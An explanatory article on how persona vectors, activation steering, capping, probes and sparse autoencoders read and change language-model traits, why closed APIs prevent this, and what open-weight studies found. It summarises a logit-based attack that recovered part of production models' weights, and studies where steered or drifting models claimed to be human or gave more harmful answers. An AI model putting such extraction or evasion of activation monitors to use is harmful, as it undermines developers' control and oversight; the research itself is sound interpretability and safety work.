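# Reading and steering a language model's character: why it takes access to the model's internals, and what can be done with closed models

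## What are activations, and how can a character trait be read from them or changed through them?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to behave as an assistant. The trained model has what users recognise as character. It may tend to flatter users or to correct them, for example, and the tendency persists from one conversation to the next. Lasting tendencies in behaviour like these are called traits, and they include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and honesty. The usual way to find out which traits a model has is to ask it questions and study the answers.

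A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it writes, and some character traits seem to correspond to patterns in them. A researcher with access to the model's internals can measure these patterns, and can also alter them to change the model's behavior. These methods come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between input and output. Developers of many leading models let the public only send and receive text, so it matters which steps of a method read activations, which change them, and which need only text.

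### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long word such as "photoperiodism" may take up several tokens (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a survey of interpretability research). The model first represents each token and its position in the text as a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers.

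In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current assistants, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Both parts compute a new list of the same length and add it to the one that came in. If h is the list on arrival, and one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

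h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running list is the residual stream. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the name reflects that a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. After layer 20, the stream is therefore the starting list plus everything the first 20 layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token and the scores into probabilities, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and computes a new stream for it.

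A model's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same whatever anyone types. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token, so they change with the input. According to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and a stream of 3,584 numbers, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096. Reading the Llama model's stream once after every layer therefore gives 131,072 numbers for a single token, or about 26 million for a 200-token answer, compared with the model's total of about eight billion weights.

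### Traits as directions

Single units inside a model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for traits such as flattery or honesty in directions rather than in single numbers in the stream. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the stream, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea back to Word2vec, an early system for representing words as lists of numbers, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a result close to "queen".

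Reading and changing traits in this way relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept can correspond to a direction, that how far an activation points in that direction reflects the strength of the concept, and that adding the direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept works like this, from a weak one, in which some do. They list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers therefore have to test whether a given trait has a usable direction.

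A direction that corresponds to one trait is called a persona vector.

### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the recipe in 2025, and a string of later papers has adopted it with small changes.

The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. In the version that *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows, a strong language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation. One prompt in each pair brings the trait out and the other suppresses it. The same model writes forty questions on which the trait is likely to show, and a rubric for scoring the answers. Twenty of the questions are for extraction and twenty for testing. This preparation needs only text. The choice of contrast affects what the vector means. *BILLY* (2025) contrasts the trait prompt with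 a neutral one ("You are a helpful assistant"), so its vectors point towards the trait from ordinary behaviour rather than from the trait's opposite.

Next, the model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, a step that also needs only text. To bring out an "evil" trait, for instance, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) includes a question about finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Five prompts of each kind and twenty questions give a hundred combinations for each kind.

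A model does not always do what the prompt asks, so another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of answers only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one less than 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a score of at least 50 for coherence, which removes garbled answers that would blur the result. Judging, too, uses only text. The method can fail at this step. Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused to write positive examples when its system prompt contained the word "evil", which left them nothing to average.

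The next step reads activations, and it is the first that requires access to the model's internals. The researcher runs each surviving answer through the model again, together with its prompt, and records the residual stream at every layer. The researcher then averages the recorded lists for the answer's tokens into one list per layer. The reason for averaging, in *SYNC* (2026), is that a persona belongs to the response as a whole and not to any single token. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) instead feeds the model 200 pairs of ready-made sentences for each trait, matched for length and topic, and reads the stream only at the last token.

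The last operation is a subtraction. Let a⁺ be the averaged list for an answer that shows the trait, a⁻ the averaged list for one that does not, and n⁺ and n⁻ the number of answers of each kind. At a given layer the persona vector is

v = (1/n⁺) Σ a⁺ − (1/n⁻) Σ a⁻

This is arithmetic on numbers already recorded, and it makes no further demand on the model.

An example with a stream of only two numbers shows why subtracting helps. Suppose the trait is politeness. On one question, the activations average (1, 3) for the polite answer and (1, 0) for the rude one. On another question, they average (3, 1) and (3, 0). The polite mean is (2, 2) and the rude mean is (2, 0), so the difference is (0, 2). The first number varies only with the question, and it cancels because both means cover the same questions. Dividing (0, 2) by its length, 2, gives the unit vector (0, 1). Reversing its sign gives the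 direction of rudeness.

The effect of the questions cancels out only to the extent that the polite and rude answers are matched by question. If the judge had thrown out the rude answer to the second question and the researcher had kept the polite one, the difference would have been (1, 2), and the "politeness" vector would have included part of the question. *Persona Vectors in Games* avoids this by keeping or dropping answers in pairs, which the general formula does not require.

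The recipe yields a separate vector for every layer, so one must be chosen. The usual practice, as Lambert describes it, is to keep the one from the layer where adding the vector changes behaviour most. Full extraction therefore requires changing activations as well as reading them. Zeng and colleagues tried five layers and six strengths for each trait, which took about ten to thirteen hours per trait on one graphics processor when they put no tight limit on the length of the answers.

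This last test matters because subtracting one mean from another always produces some vector, whether or not the model has a direction for the trait. To get evidence that the vector is related to politeness, researchers add it and check whether the answers become more polite, preferably on questions that weren't used to extract it. Even a positive result is limited evidence. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, and that a vector that works may not be the only or complete representation of its trait.

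### Monitoring by projection

With a vector in hand, the simplest use is to measure. The projection of an activation h onto a unit-length vector v, written ⟨h, v⟩, is what one gets by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It is a single number, and it says how far h points along v. Take h = (2, −1) and the politeness vector v = (0, 1):

⟨h, v⟩ = 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1

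The −1 means little until it is compared with the values that the same model produces at the same layer in ordinary conversation. If most of those values are above 1, this activation is unusually far towards rudeness.

When to take the measurement depends on its purpose. Lambert describes a projection taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, as a forecast of how strongly the trait will appear in the answer. A monitor could then raise a flag before the user sees any of the answer. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, average over the tokens of each answer and follow the projection from turn to turn, which shows persona drift, a gradual movement away from the model's usual character. Monitoring only reads activations, so it doesn't change what the model writes. Before training, a developer can also compare projections for the texts in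 a training set to find those likely to push the model's character in an unwanted direction.

### Steering

Steering changes the stream while the model is writing. At the chosen layer, the software adds a multiple of the persona vector to the activation, and the layers above carry on from the altered list:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. With α = 3, the activation (2, −1) becomes (2, 2). The first number stays the same, and the second moves towards politeness. A negative α moves it away from politeness. Once somebody has extracted the vector, you can steer the model by changing its activations without reading any. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the effect lasts only while the software keeps adding the vector.

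Papers differ on where they add the vector. Lu and colleagues steer at every token position, while *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steers only at the tokens of the answer. Papers also scale the vector differently, which makes their steering strengths hard to compare. In the toy example, α = 1.5 with the undivided vector (0, 2) has the same effect as α = 3 with (0, 1). Feng and colleagues vary α between −1 and 2, Zeng and colleagues vary it between 0 and 2.5, and Lu and colleagues set their strengths relative to the average length of the stream at the layer in question.

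In a typical result, Feng and colleagues steered answers with an "outgoing" vector, and a judge's score rose from 45 at α = 0 to 85 at α = 1 and 98 at α = 2. Their "dependable" vector barely changed the score for that trait, which was already near 94. Lambert adds that nobody has properly established how strong the steering can be before its effect weakens or reverses.

A developer can also add the vector during further training and remove it afterwards, to try to keep the model from acquiring the trait. Because the vector already shifts the activations toward the trait, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data.

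### Activation capping

Plain steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that needed no correction. Lu and colleagues devised activation capping to step in only when the projection leaves its normal range. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v has unit length and τ is a threshold fixed in advance. Take h = (2, −1), v = (0, 1) and τ = 1. The projection is −1, and subtracting the threshold gives −2. The smaller of −2 and 0 is −2. Taking away −2 times v means adding (0, 2), so the result is (2, 1), whose projection is exactly 1. For an activation of (2, 3) the projection is 3, the bracket comes to min(2, 0) = 0, and nothing changes. Steering with α = 3 would have sent that same activation to (2, 6).

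The rule works only if v has unit length. If v were (0, 2), the projection of (2, −1) would be −2, the correction would be three times (0, 2), and the result would be (2, 5), far beyond the threshold. The word "cap" is slightly misleading, since the formula sets a floor. Replacing min with max turns it into a ceiling, which suits a trait such as sycophancy.

In the original work, v represents the model's usual assistant self rather than a single trait. Lu and colleagues had their models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. They call the result the Assistant Axis, and a high projection on it means the model is behaving as its usual assistant self. To choose τ, they computed projections for 912,000 recorded answers, some in role and some not, and tried thresholds at four points in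 that distribution. The 25th percentile best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving the model's abilities. Capping one layer was not enough in practice, so they capped 8 neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping is the most demanding of the three uses because the software has to read the activation for every token at each of those layers, compare it with the threshold and, if necessary, replace it before the next layer runs.

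### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is deceptive, from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation by a set of learned numbers and adds a constant. Training on labelled examples adjusts a probe's numbers to make its predictions as accurate as possible, whereas a persona vector comes from subtracting one average activation from another.

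A probe only reads activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the stream, but the model may not use it, and a flexible enough probe can pick up accidental patterns. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. A stronger check is to remove the activation's component along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If that direction were (0, 1), for example, the removal would turn (2, −1) into (2, 0). Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

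Unlike probes and persona vectors, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to name the trait beforehand. It is a separate network that learns to convert each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the activation from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and non-zero entries in the list. Each non-zero entry is called a feature. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly, and some features correspond to recognisable concepts.

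Training a sparse autoencoder and using it to inspect a model both require reading activations, and training requires reading them over a large body of text. Each feature also has a direction in the stream, so a researcher can steer with it by adding that direction to the activations, as before, which requires writing to them. Feature labels call for some caution, since Barez and colleagues report that many may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

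## Why can this not be done through an ordinary API?

An API lets a customer's software send text to a hosted model and get text back. This is enough for the text-only steps of the persona-vector recipe, but the customer can't complete the step that reads the model's activations, because an ordinary API doesn't return them. The customer can't steer the model this way either, because an ordinary API provides no way to change the activations.

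### Levels of access

AI auditors sort outsiders' access to a model into levels, with names taken from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. White-box access lets an outsider read and alter the weights and activations, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The paper also defines a separate category, outside-the-box access, for documents and data about how the developer built and tested the model.

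| Access | What the outsider has | What it allows for a trait such as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text in, text out | Asking test questions and scoring the answers |
| Grey-box | Text, plus some extra such as token probabilities or a fine-tuning service | Also seeing how close the model came to a different answer, or shifting the trait by further training |
| White-box | Weights and activations, to read and to alter | Also persona vectors, projection, steering, capping, probes and sparse autoencoders |
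| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal test results | Looking for the origin of the trait, without measuring it in the running model |

Papers draw the boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access in different places. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes both fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data and a limited view of activations as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and system prompts of a deployed model but none of its internals. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" may therefore have read some activations or none.

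Third-party access to the most capable systems is often limited to black-box access, the lowest level, and depends on the developer's discretion (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

### What commercial APIs return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, lists no field that returns activations and no setting that accepts them. The reply contains the message, the reason the model stopped writing and a count of the tokens used. A customer can also request log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote and to up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. GPT-4's vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens, so 20 alternatives would be about 0.02 per cent of it.

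For many models, customers can't get even these probabilities. OpenAI warns that support for individual settings varies, particularly among its newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor to the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that no reasoning model had offered log probabilities since o1-preview, the first such model. In a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of the GPT-5.4 series received the log probability of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. These are customers' reports, not company statements, and the settings may have changed since. On Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that requesting log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an error. That request went through an interface for OpenAI-style requests,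 so the error doesn't show whether Google's own format returned them.

Customers also see little of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users get only a summary, "for safety". The API can also send the full reasoning in encrypted form. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes this arrangement at two providers, where the customer's software receives a block of unreadable data and sends it back with the next request. OpenAI does let companies that host its open-weight model gpt-oss return the raw reasoning, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

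Raw reasoning would help an outsider in other ways, but it is still text that the model writes one token at a time, like the answer. The activations behind each token stay on the server. Wang (2026) likewise concludes in *Nautilus Compass* that people who use Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini cannot apply persona vectors, because the vectors require weights or activations.

### Why text does not reveal the activations

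Llama-3.1-8B computes 131,072 residual stream numbers for each token that a user receives. Stored at 16 bits each, those numbers occupy about two million bits. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, so a great many internal states must lead to the same token.

A toy model with a stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens illustrates this. The first token's score is the first number, the second token's score is the second number, and the third token's score is the sum of the two. If the final activation is (2, −1), the scores are 2, −1 and 1, and the software picks the first token. If it is (5, −3), the scores are 5, −3 and 2, and the software picks the first token again. If the second number tracks politeness, as in the earlier examples, the second activation is much ruder than the first, but the user sees the same token in both cases.

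A long answer provides more evidence than one token, which is why test questions can measure character. But text of any length doesn't contain the activations, which the model computes from the text so far and its own weights. Anyone who has the weights can recover the activations by running a saved conversation through the model again, as the extraction recipe does. An outsider without the weights can't do this computation, even with the full text.

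### What token probabilities reveal

The last step of the calculation is a partial exception. Let h be the final activation, after the last layer and its rescaling step, and let W be a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The scores, known as logits, are

z = Wh

In the toy model, the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the third score always equals the sum of the first two. An outsider who collected several lists of scores would notice that they vary in only two independent ways, and could conclude that h contains two numbers. In a real model, a list of 100,000 scores likewise varies in only a few thousand independent ways. An API that returns probabilities instead of scores hides little of this, because an outsider can recover the scores from the probabilities, except for a constant added to all of them.

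Two groups exploited this in 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reconstructed full lists of scores from the limited information that OpenAI's API returned. For less than $20, they recovered all of W for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their streams were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. OpenAI confirmed the widths. The group also worked out the width of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request, and did not attempt to extract that model's W.

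Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently reached a similar result in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the lists varied in between 4,600 and 4,650 independent ways. They estimated the true number at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty readings would raise the count. The estimate is reasonable but less certain than the other group's, which OpenAI confirmed.

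For someone interested in character, the finding is of limited use. Even the recovered W is ambiguous. For any invertible square table G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

so an outsider cannot tell the true W and h from a version in which G has mixed the numbers together. W is also a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million weights, which is roughly 2 per cent of the total. The layers before it include non-linear operations that nobody can simply undo from the scores. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack past one layer. Researchers usually read traits from the middle of the stack, and the scores give no direct view of those layers, although a monitor can still make some use of token probabilities.

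Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google quickly changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the group proposed refusing requests that both adjust the scores and ask for probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues would rather providers kept such access open. They showed that the set of scores a model can produce acts as a fingerprint, which a customer could use to detect unannounced changes to the model. The customer could not tell from a change in the fingerprint whether the new model was more sycophantic. OpenAI's reference page still lists score adjustments and log probabilities as options, subject to restrictions on particular models.

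### Why steering is further out of reach

To let a customer steer a model through an API, the provider's software would have to accept a vector, a layer and a strength, then change the residual stream at every token as the model runs.

The closest thing on offer is the logit bias, with which a customer adds a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of chosen tokens. It has an exact relation to steering at the very end of the calculation:

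W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

Adding αv to the final activation has the same effect as adding the fixed list αWv to the scores. In the toy model, adding (0, 3) to h raises the three scores by 0, 3 and 3, whatever h was. So a customer who knew W and v and could adjust every token's score could imitate steering at the last step.

A fixed adjustment to the token scores gives much less control than steering at a middle layer. It raises or lowers each token's score by the same amount at every position. This can make "brilliant" rarer, but it gives poor control over whether the model praises a weak essay, since praise and criticism share most of their words. Later layers combine a middle-layer change with the rest of the context, so its effect on the scores can differ from one token to the next.

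Activation capping requires even more access because it involves reading activations as well as changing them. A customer can change the activations indirectly by rewriting the prompt, but can't choose the direction and size of the change or check what it was.

### Developers' reasons for withholding access

Carlini and colleagues report that developers usually justify secrecy by citing competition and safety. Privacy and cost are other possible reasons. How convincing these reasons are depends a good deal on what the outsider requests, since the full stream at every layer is much more information than one projection per answer.

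The fear of copying has some basis. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that more access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with activations and gradients (numbers showing how a small change to each weight would alter the result) might recover parts of a model's weights. Competitors can also train their own models on another model's output, a practice called distillation. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted OpenAI's decision to hide raw reasoning as partly an attempt to stop this.

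There is little evidence that activations would let someone steal a large model's weights. Carlini and colleagues explain that earlier attacks recovering entire networks worked on small, simple ones and do not scale to production language models. Full activations would presumably still help someone copy a model, since they show each layer's inputs and outputs, but a single sycophancy score per token would help very little.

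Security is a stronger reason, especially for not letting the public alter activations. Charnock and colleagues note that interventions on a model's internals can bring out dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning misses. An evaluator could use such an intervention to find those capabilities before release, but a criminal could use it to get help with an attack. Security is a weaker reason to refuse vetted evaluators, for whom Charnock and colleagues propose an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, backed by audit trails, non-disclosure agreements and accounts that expire. Someone who only receives a projection can't use it to change the model's behaviour directly, although an attacker might use it to learn which prompts move the model away from its intended behaviour.

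Users' privacy is a poor reason to deny customers the activations from their own conversations, because the model computes them from text that the customers mostly already have. The exception is hidden text, such as the system prompt that a business often adds when it builds a product on a model. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from output probabilities, and activations might well reveal more. Privacy also matters if outside researchers run their own programs on servers that handle other people's conversations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which describes tools for studying models remotely, discusses Garçon, a system that Anthropic built for its own staff. Each researcher using Garçon needs a separate copy of the model, because the system lets them run arbitrary code, which makes sharing a copy unsafe.

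The cost of serving activations is easy to estimate. Take a model with 80 layers, as in Llama 3.3 70B, and a stream of 8,192 numbers, the width that Carlini and colleagues list for the slightly smaller LLaMA 65B. One token produces

80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers

At two bytes each, the activations for one token take up 1.3 megabytes, while the token's text takes up a few bytes. An answer of 1,000 tokens comes to 1.3 gigabytes, and a million such answers to 1.3 petabytes. No company could easily send that much data with every reply.

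Most of the methods need far less data. The extraction recipe averages over the tokens of an answer, which leaves 1.3 megabytes however long the answer is, so 200 answers take about 260 megabytes. A projection at one layer is a single number per token, and computing it takes 8,192 multiplications, which is negligible for a model with 70 billion weights. Sparse autoencoders need much more data because they learn from a large body of text. Saving the stream at just one layer for a billion tokens would take about 16 terabytes.

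Providing access to a model's internals may cost more in engineering than in computing. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the available software in 2024, three common programs for serving language models to many users (vLLM, Hugging Face's TGI and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM) offered only black-box access. A provider that used one of these would have had to modify it and then maintain the changes. Charnock and colleagues write that safeguards for outside evaluators also take up staff time that a developer may not be able to spare.

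### Open weights on someone else's server

Unless the developer cooperates, an outsider needs open weights to read or steer a model's activations, but open weights alone are not enough. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company's API. A customer who sends text to a hosted Llama model and gets only text back can't read or change its activations, so they have the same black-box access as a customer of a closed model.

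The customer of the open-weight model can get around this by saving the conversation, downloading the weights and running the text through their own copy to recompute the activations. These will match the host's activations only if the host is serving the published weights and hasn't inserted a hidden prompt. Compression can also cause small differences, since hosts often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. With this method, the customer can only measure the activations after the conversation. To steer the model during the conversation, they have to run it themselves or find a host that allows steering.

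Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights, which is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes. The table also gives the smallest number of 80-gigabyte graphics processors that could hold the weights.

| Model size | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB (2 processors) | 70 GB (1) | 35 GB (1) |
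| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (25) | 1,000 GB (13) | 500 GB (7) |

These are minimums, because the software also needs memory for the conversation and for any activations the researcher wants to keep. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces computation, but all the weights normally have to stay in memory.

A university group with a few good processors can study a model of 70 billion weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for well-equipped laboratories at about that size. To study larger models, researchers have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experiments to the split, which takes substantial engineering. Compression makes larger models more manageable, but a persona vector extracted from a compressed copy is strictly a vector for that copy, so a careful researcher would check that it works on the original.

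Hardware and engineering demands seem to have kept interpretability research on small models even when more capable open-weight ones were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The survey doesn't show why researchers chose smaller models, but cost and difficulty are plausible explanations.

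### Shared research services

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, is meant to remove that obstacle. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared hardware and lets researchers work on their internals remotely. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source extension of PyTorch, the programming library used for most of this research.

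NNsight records an experiment as a list of operations and the points in the model where they connect. At these points, the experiment can copy an activation out or put a changed one back. NNsight sends the list to the server, which carries out the operations as the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In one demonstration, a few lines of code set three numbers inside the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to 10, and the model completed a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". The same mechanism could add a persona vector or apply a cap.

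Doing the work on the server also avoids most of the data transfer. To measure a trait, a researcher can upload the persona vector, have the server compute the projections, and download a few numbers per answer instead of gigabytes of activations. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's machine for editing and back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster than Petals for experiments that changed activations, and about as fast for ordinary text generation. NDIF also took less time than loading a model on one's own machines for models of about 3 billion weights or more.

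Many researchers can use one loaded model at once, because each experiment changes only its own run without altering the stored weights. They can use only the models that NDIF chooses to host, and a model's original developer can require permission. The team also ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights would take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

NDIF cannot host closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude because it has no access to their weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for the companies that own these models to offer the same kind of access while keeping the weights secret.

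## Which open-weight models have the methods been tested on, and what did the tests find?

Most published studies of persona vectors use open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used vectors from a Llama model with 3 billion weights to show people how a system prompt might change a chatbot. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traced personas to particular layers in two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) looked for emotions in two models of similar size. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) used models of up to 14 billion weights. The Assistant Axis study by Lu and colleagues and Jalal-Kamali's *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) both used Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in these studies.

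Nearly all of these models are dense, meaning that they use every weight to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead replaces the MLP in a layer with several separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores (*MASCing*, 2026). The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights (for Gemma-4-E4B, its "effective" size).

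| Study | Models | Architecture | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Dense | Role vectors, projection, steering, capping | Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama |
| Jalal-Kamali | Llama 3.3 70B | Dense | Probe, steering, removing a direction | Steering moved the rate of clarifying questions between 0 and 86 per cent |
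| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | Dense (Qwen); mixture-of-experts, reasoning-trained (gpt-oss) | Persona vectors for 53 traits | Steering mostly strengthened traits that the models seldom showed |
| *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Dense, reasoning-trained | Persona vectors during reasoning | Steering towards an "arbiter" ended the reasoning once it had settled on a solution |
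| *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* | OLMo-3-7B, Apertus-8B | Dense | Persona vectors at successive stages of training | Usable vectors within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo's pretraining |
| *Steering at the Source* | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | Vectors from separate parts of each layer | The persona direction changes sharply after one attention part |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Qwen2.5-7B | Dense | Persona vector for altruism in strategic games | Stable effects at layer 20 |
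| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | Dense | Emotion vectors | The main axis tracked how pleasant an emotion is |
| *Neural Transparency* | Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | Persona vectors for 16 paired traits | Vectors for warning users about the effects of a system prompt |

### Where the assistant sits among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied where a model's usual assistant character lies among all the characters it can play. They had each model play 275 roles, answering 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A judge marked each answer as fully in role, partly in role or out of role. The researchers averaged the activations for full and partial performances separately, which gave up to two vectors per role and between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

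To see how the roles differed, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Suppose three roles have the vectors (−3, 0.5), (0, −1) and (3, 0.5). These differ mainly in the first number, so the first direction, or component, is (1, 0). It accounts for 18 of the 19.5 units of squared variation, or 92 per cent.

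In the real models, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles, even though the stream has thousands of numbers. Across 18,777 answers to everyday chat messages, the same components accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in the activations. The rest probably reflects the topic and wording of each answer.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues couldn't compare the directions themselves, because each model has its own stream, so they compared the roles' positions along them. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants sat towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. The models' ordinary answers fell within 3 per cent of the range from the consultants' end, but well inside the range on the other components.

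The models agreed less on the second and third components. On the second, Qwen and Llama still correlated strongly (0.89), but Gemma correlated with each of them at less than 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and neither resembled Gemma. The models seem to share one broad distinction, between the assistant and all other characters, but to differ in how they arrange those other characters. Three dense models are a small sample for predicting how another model would arrange them.

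Lu and colleagues then steered the models along the axis to check whether it affected behaviour. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher and lawyer. The models normally still described themselves as AI when playing these roles, but did so less often when steered away from the assistant. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that built it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

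### Drift and harmful answers

For the study of persona drift, three frontier models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) took turns playing the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI. The model under study had no system prompt. Its projection on the Assistant Axis stayed near the usual range in coding and writing but fell much lower in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three models under study and all three simulated users. The user's latest message largely determined the next answer's projection on the axis.

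Lu and colleagues also tested whether models with a low projection give more harmful answers. They opened each conversation by giving the model one of the 275 roles and one of ten harmless questions, then followed each of these 2,750 openings with each of 440 harmful requests, such as one for ransomware strategies. Harmful second answers were more common when the first answer's projection was further from the assistant. The correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model.

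The projection accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation, which is the square of those figures. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has moved towards. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers at the assistant end rarely led to harm, so a monitor could treat a high projection as fairly reassuring and check the text more closely when the projection is low. The role prompt affects both the projection and the later answer, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the change in activations causes the harm.

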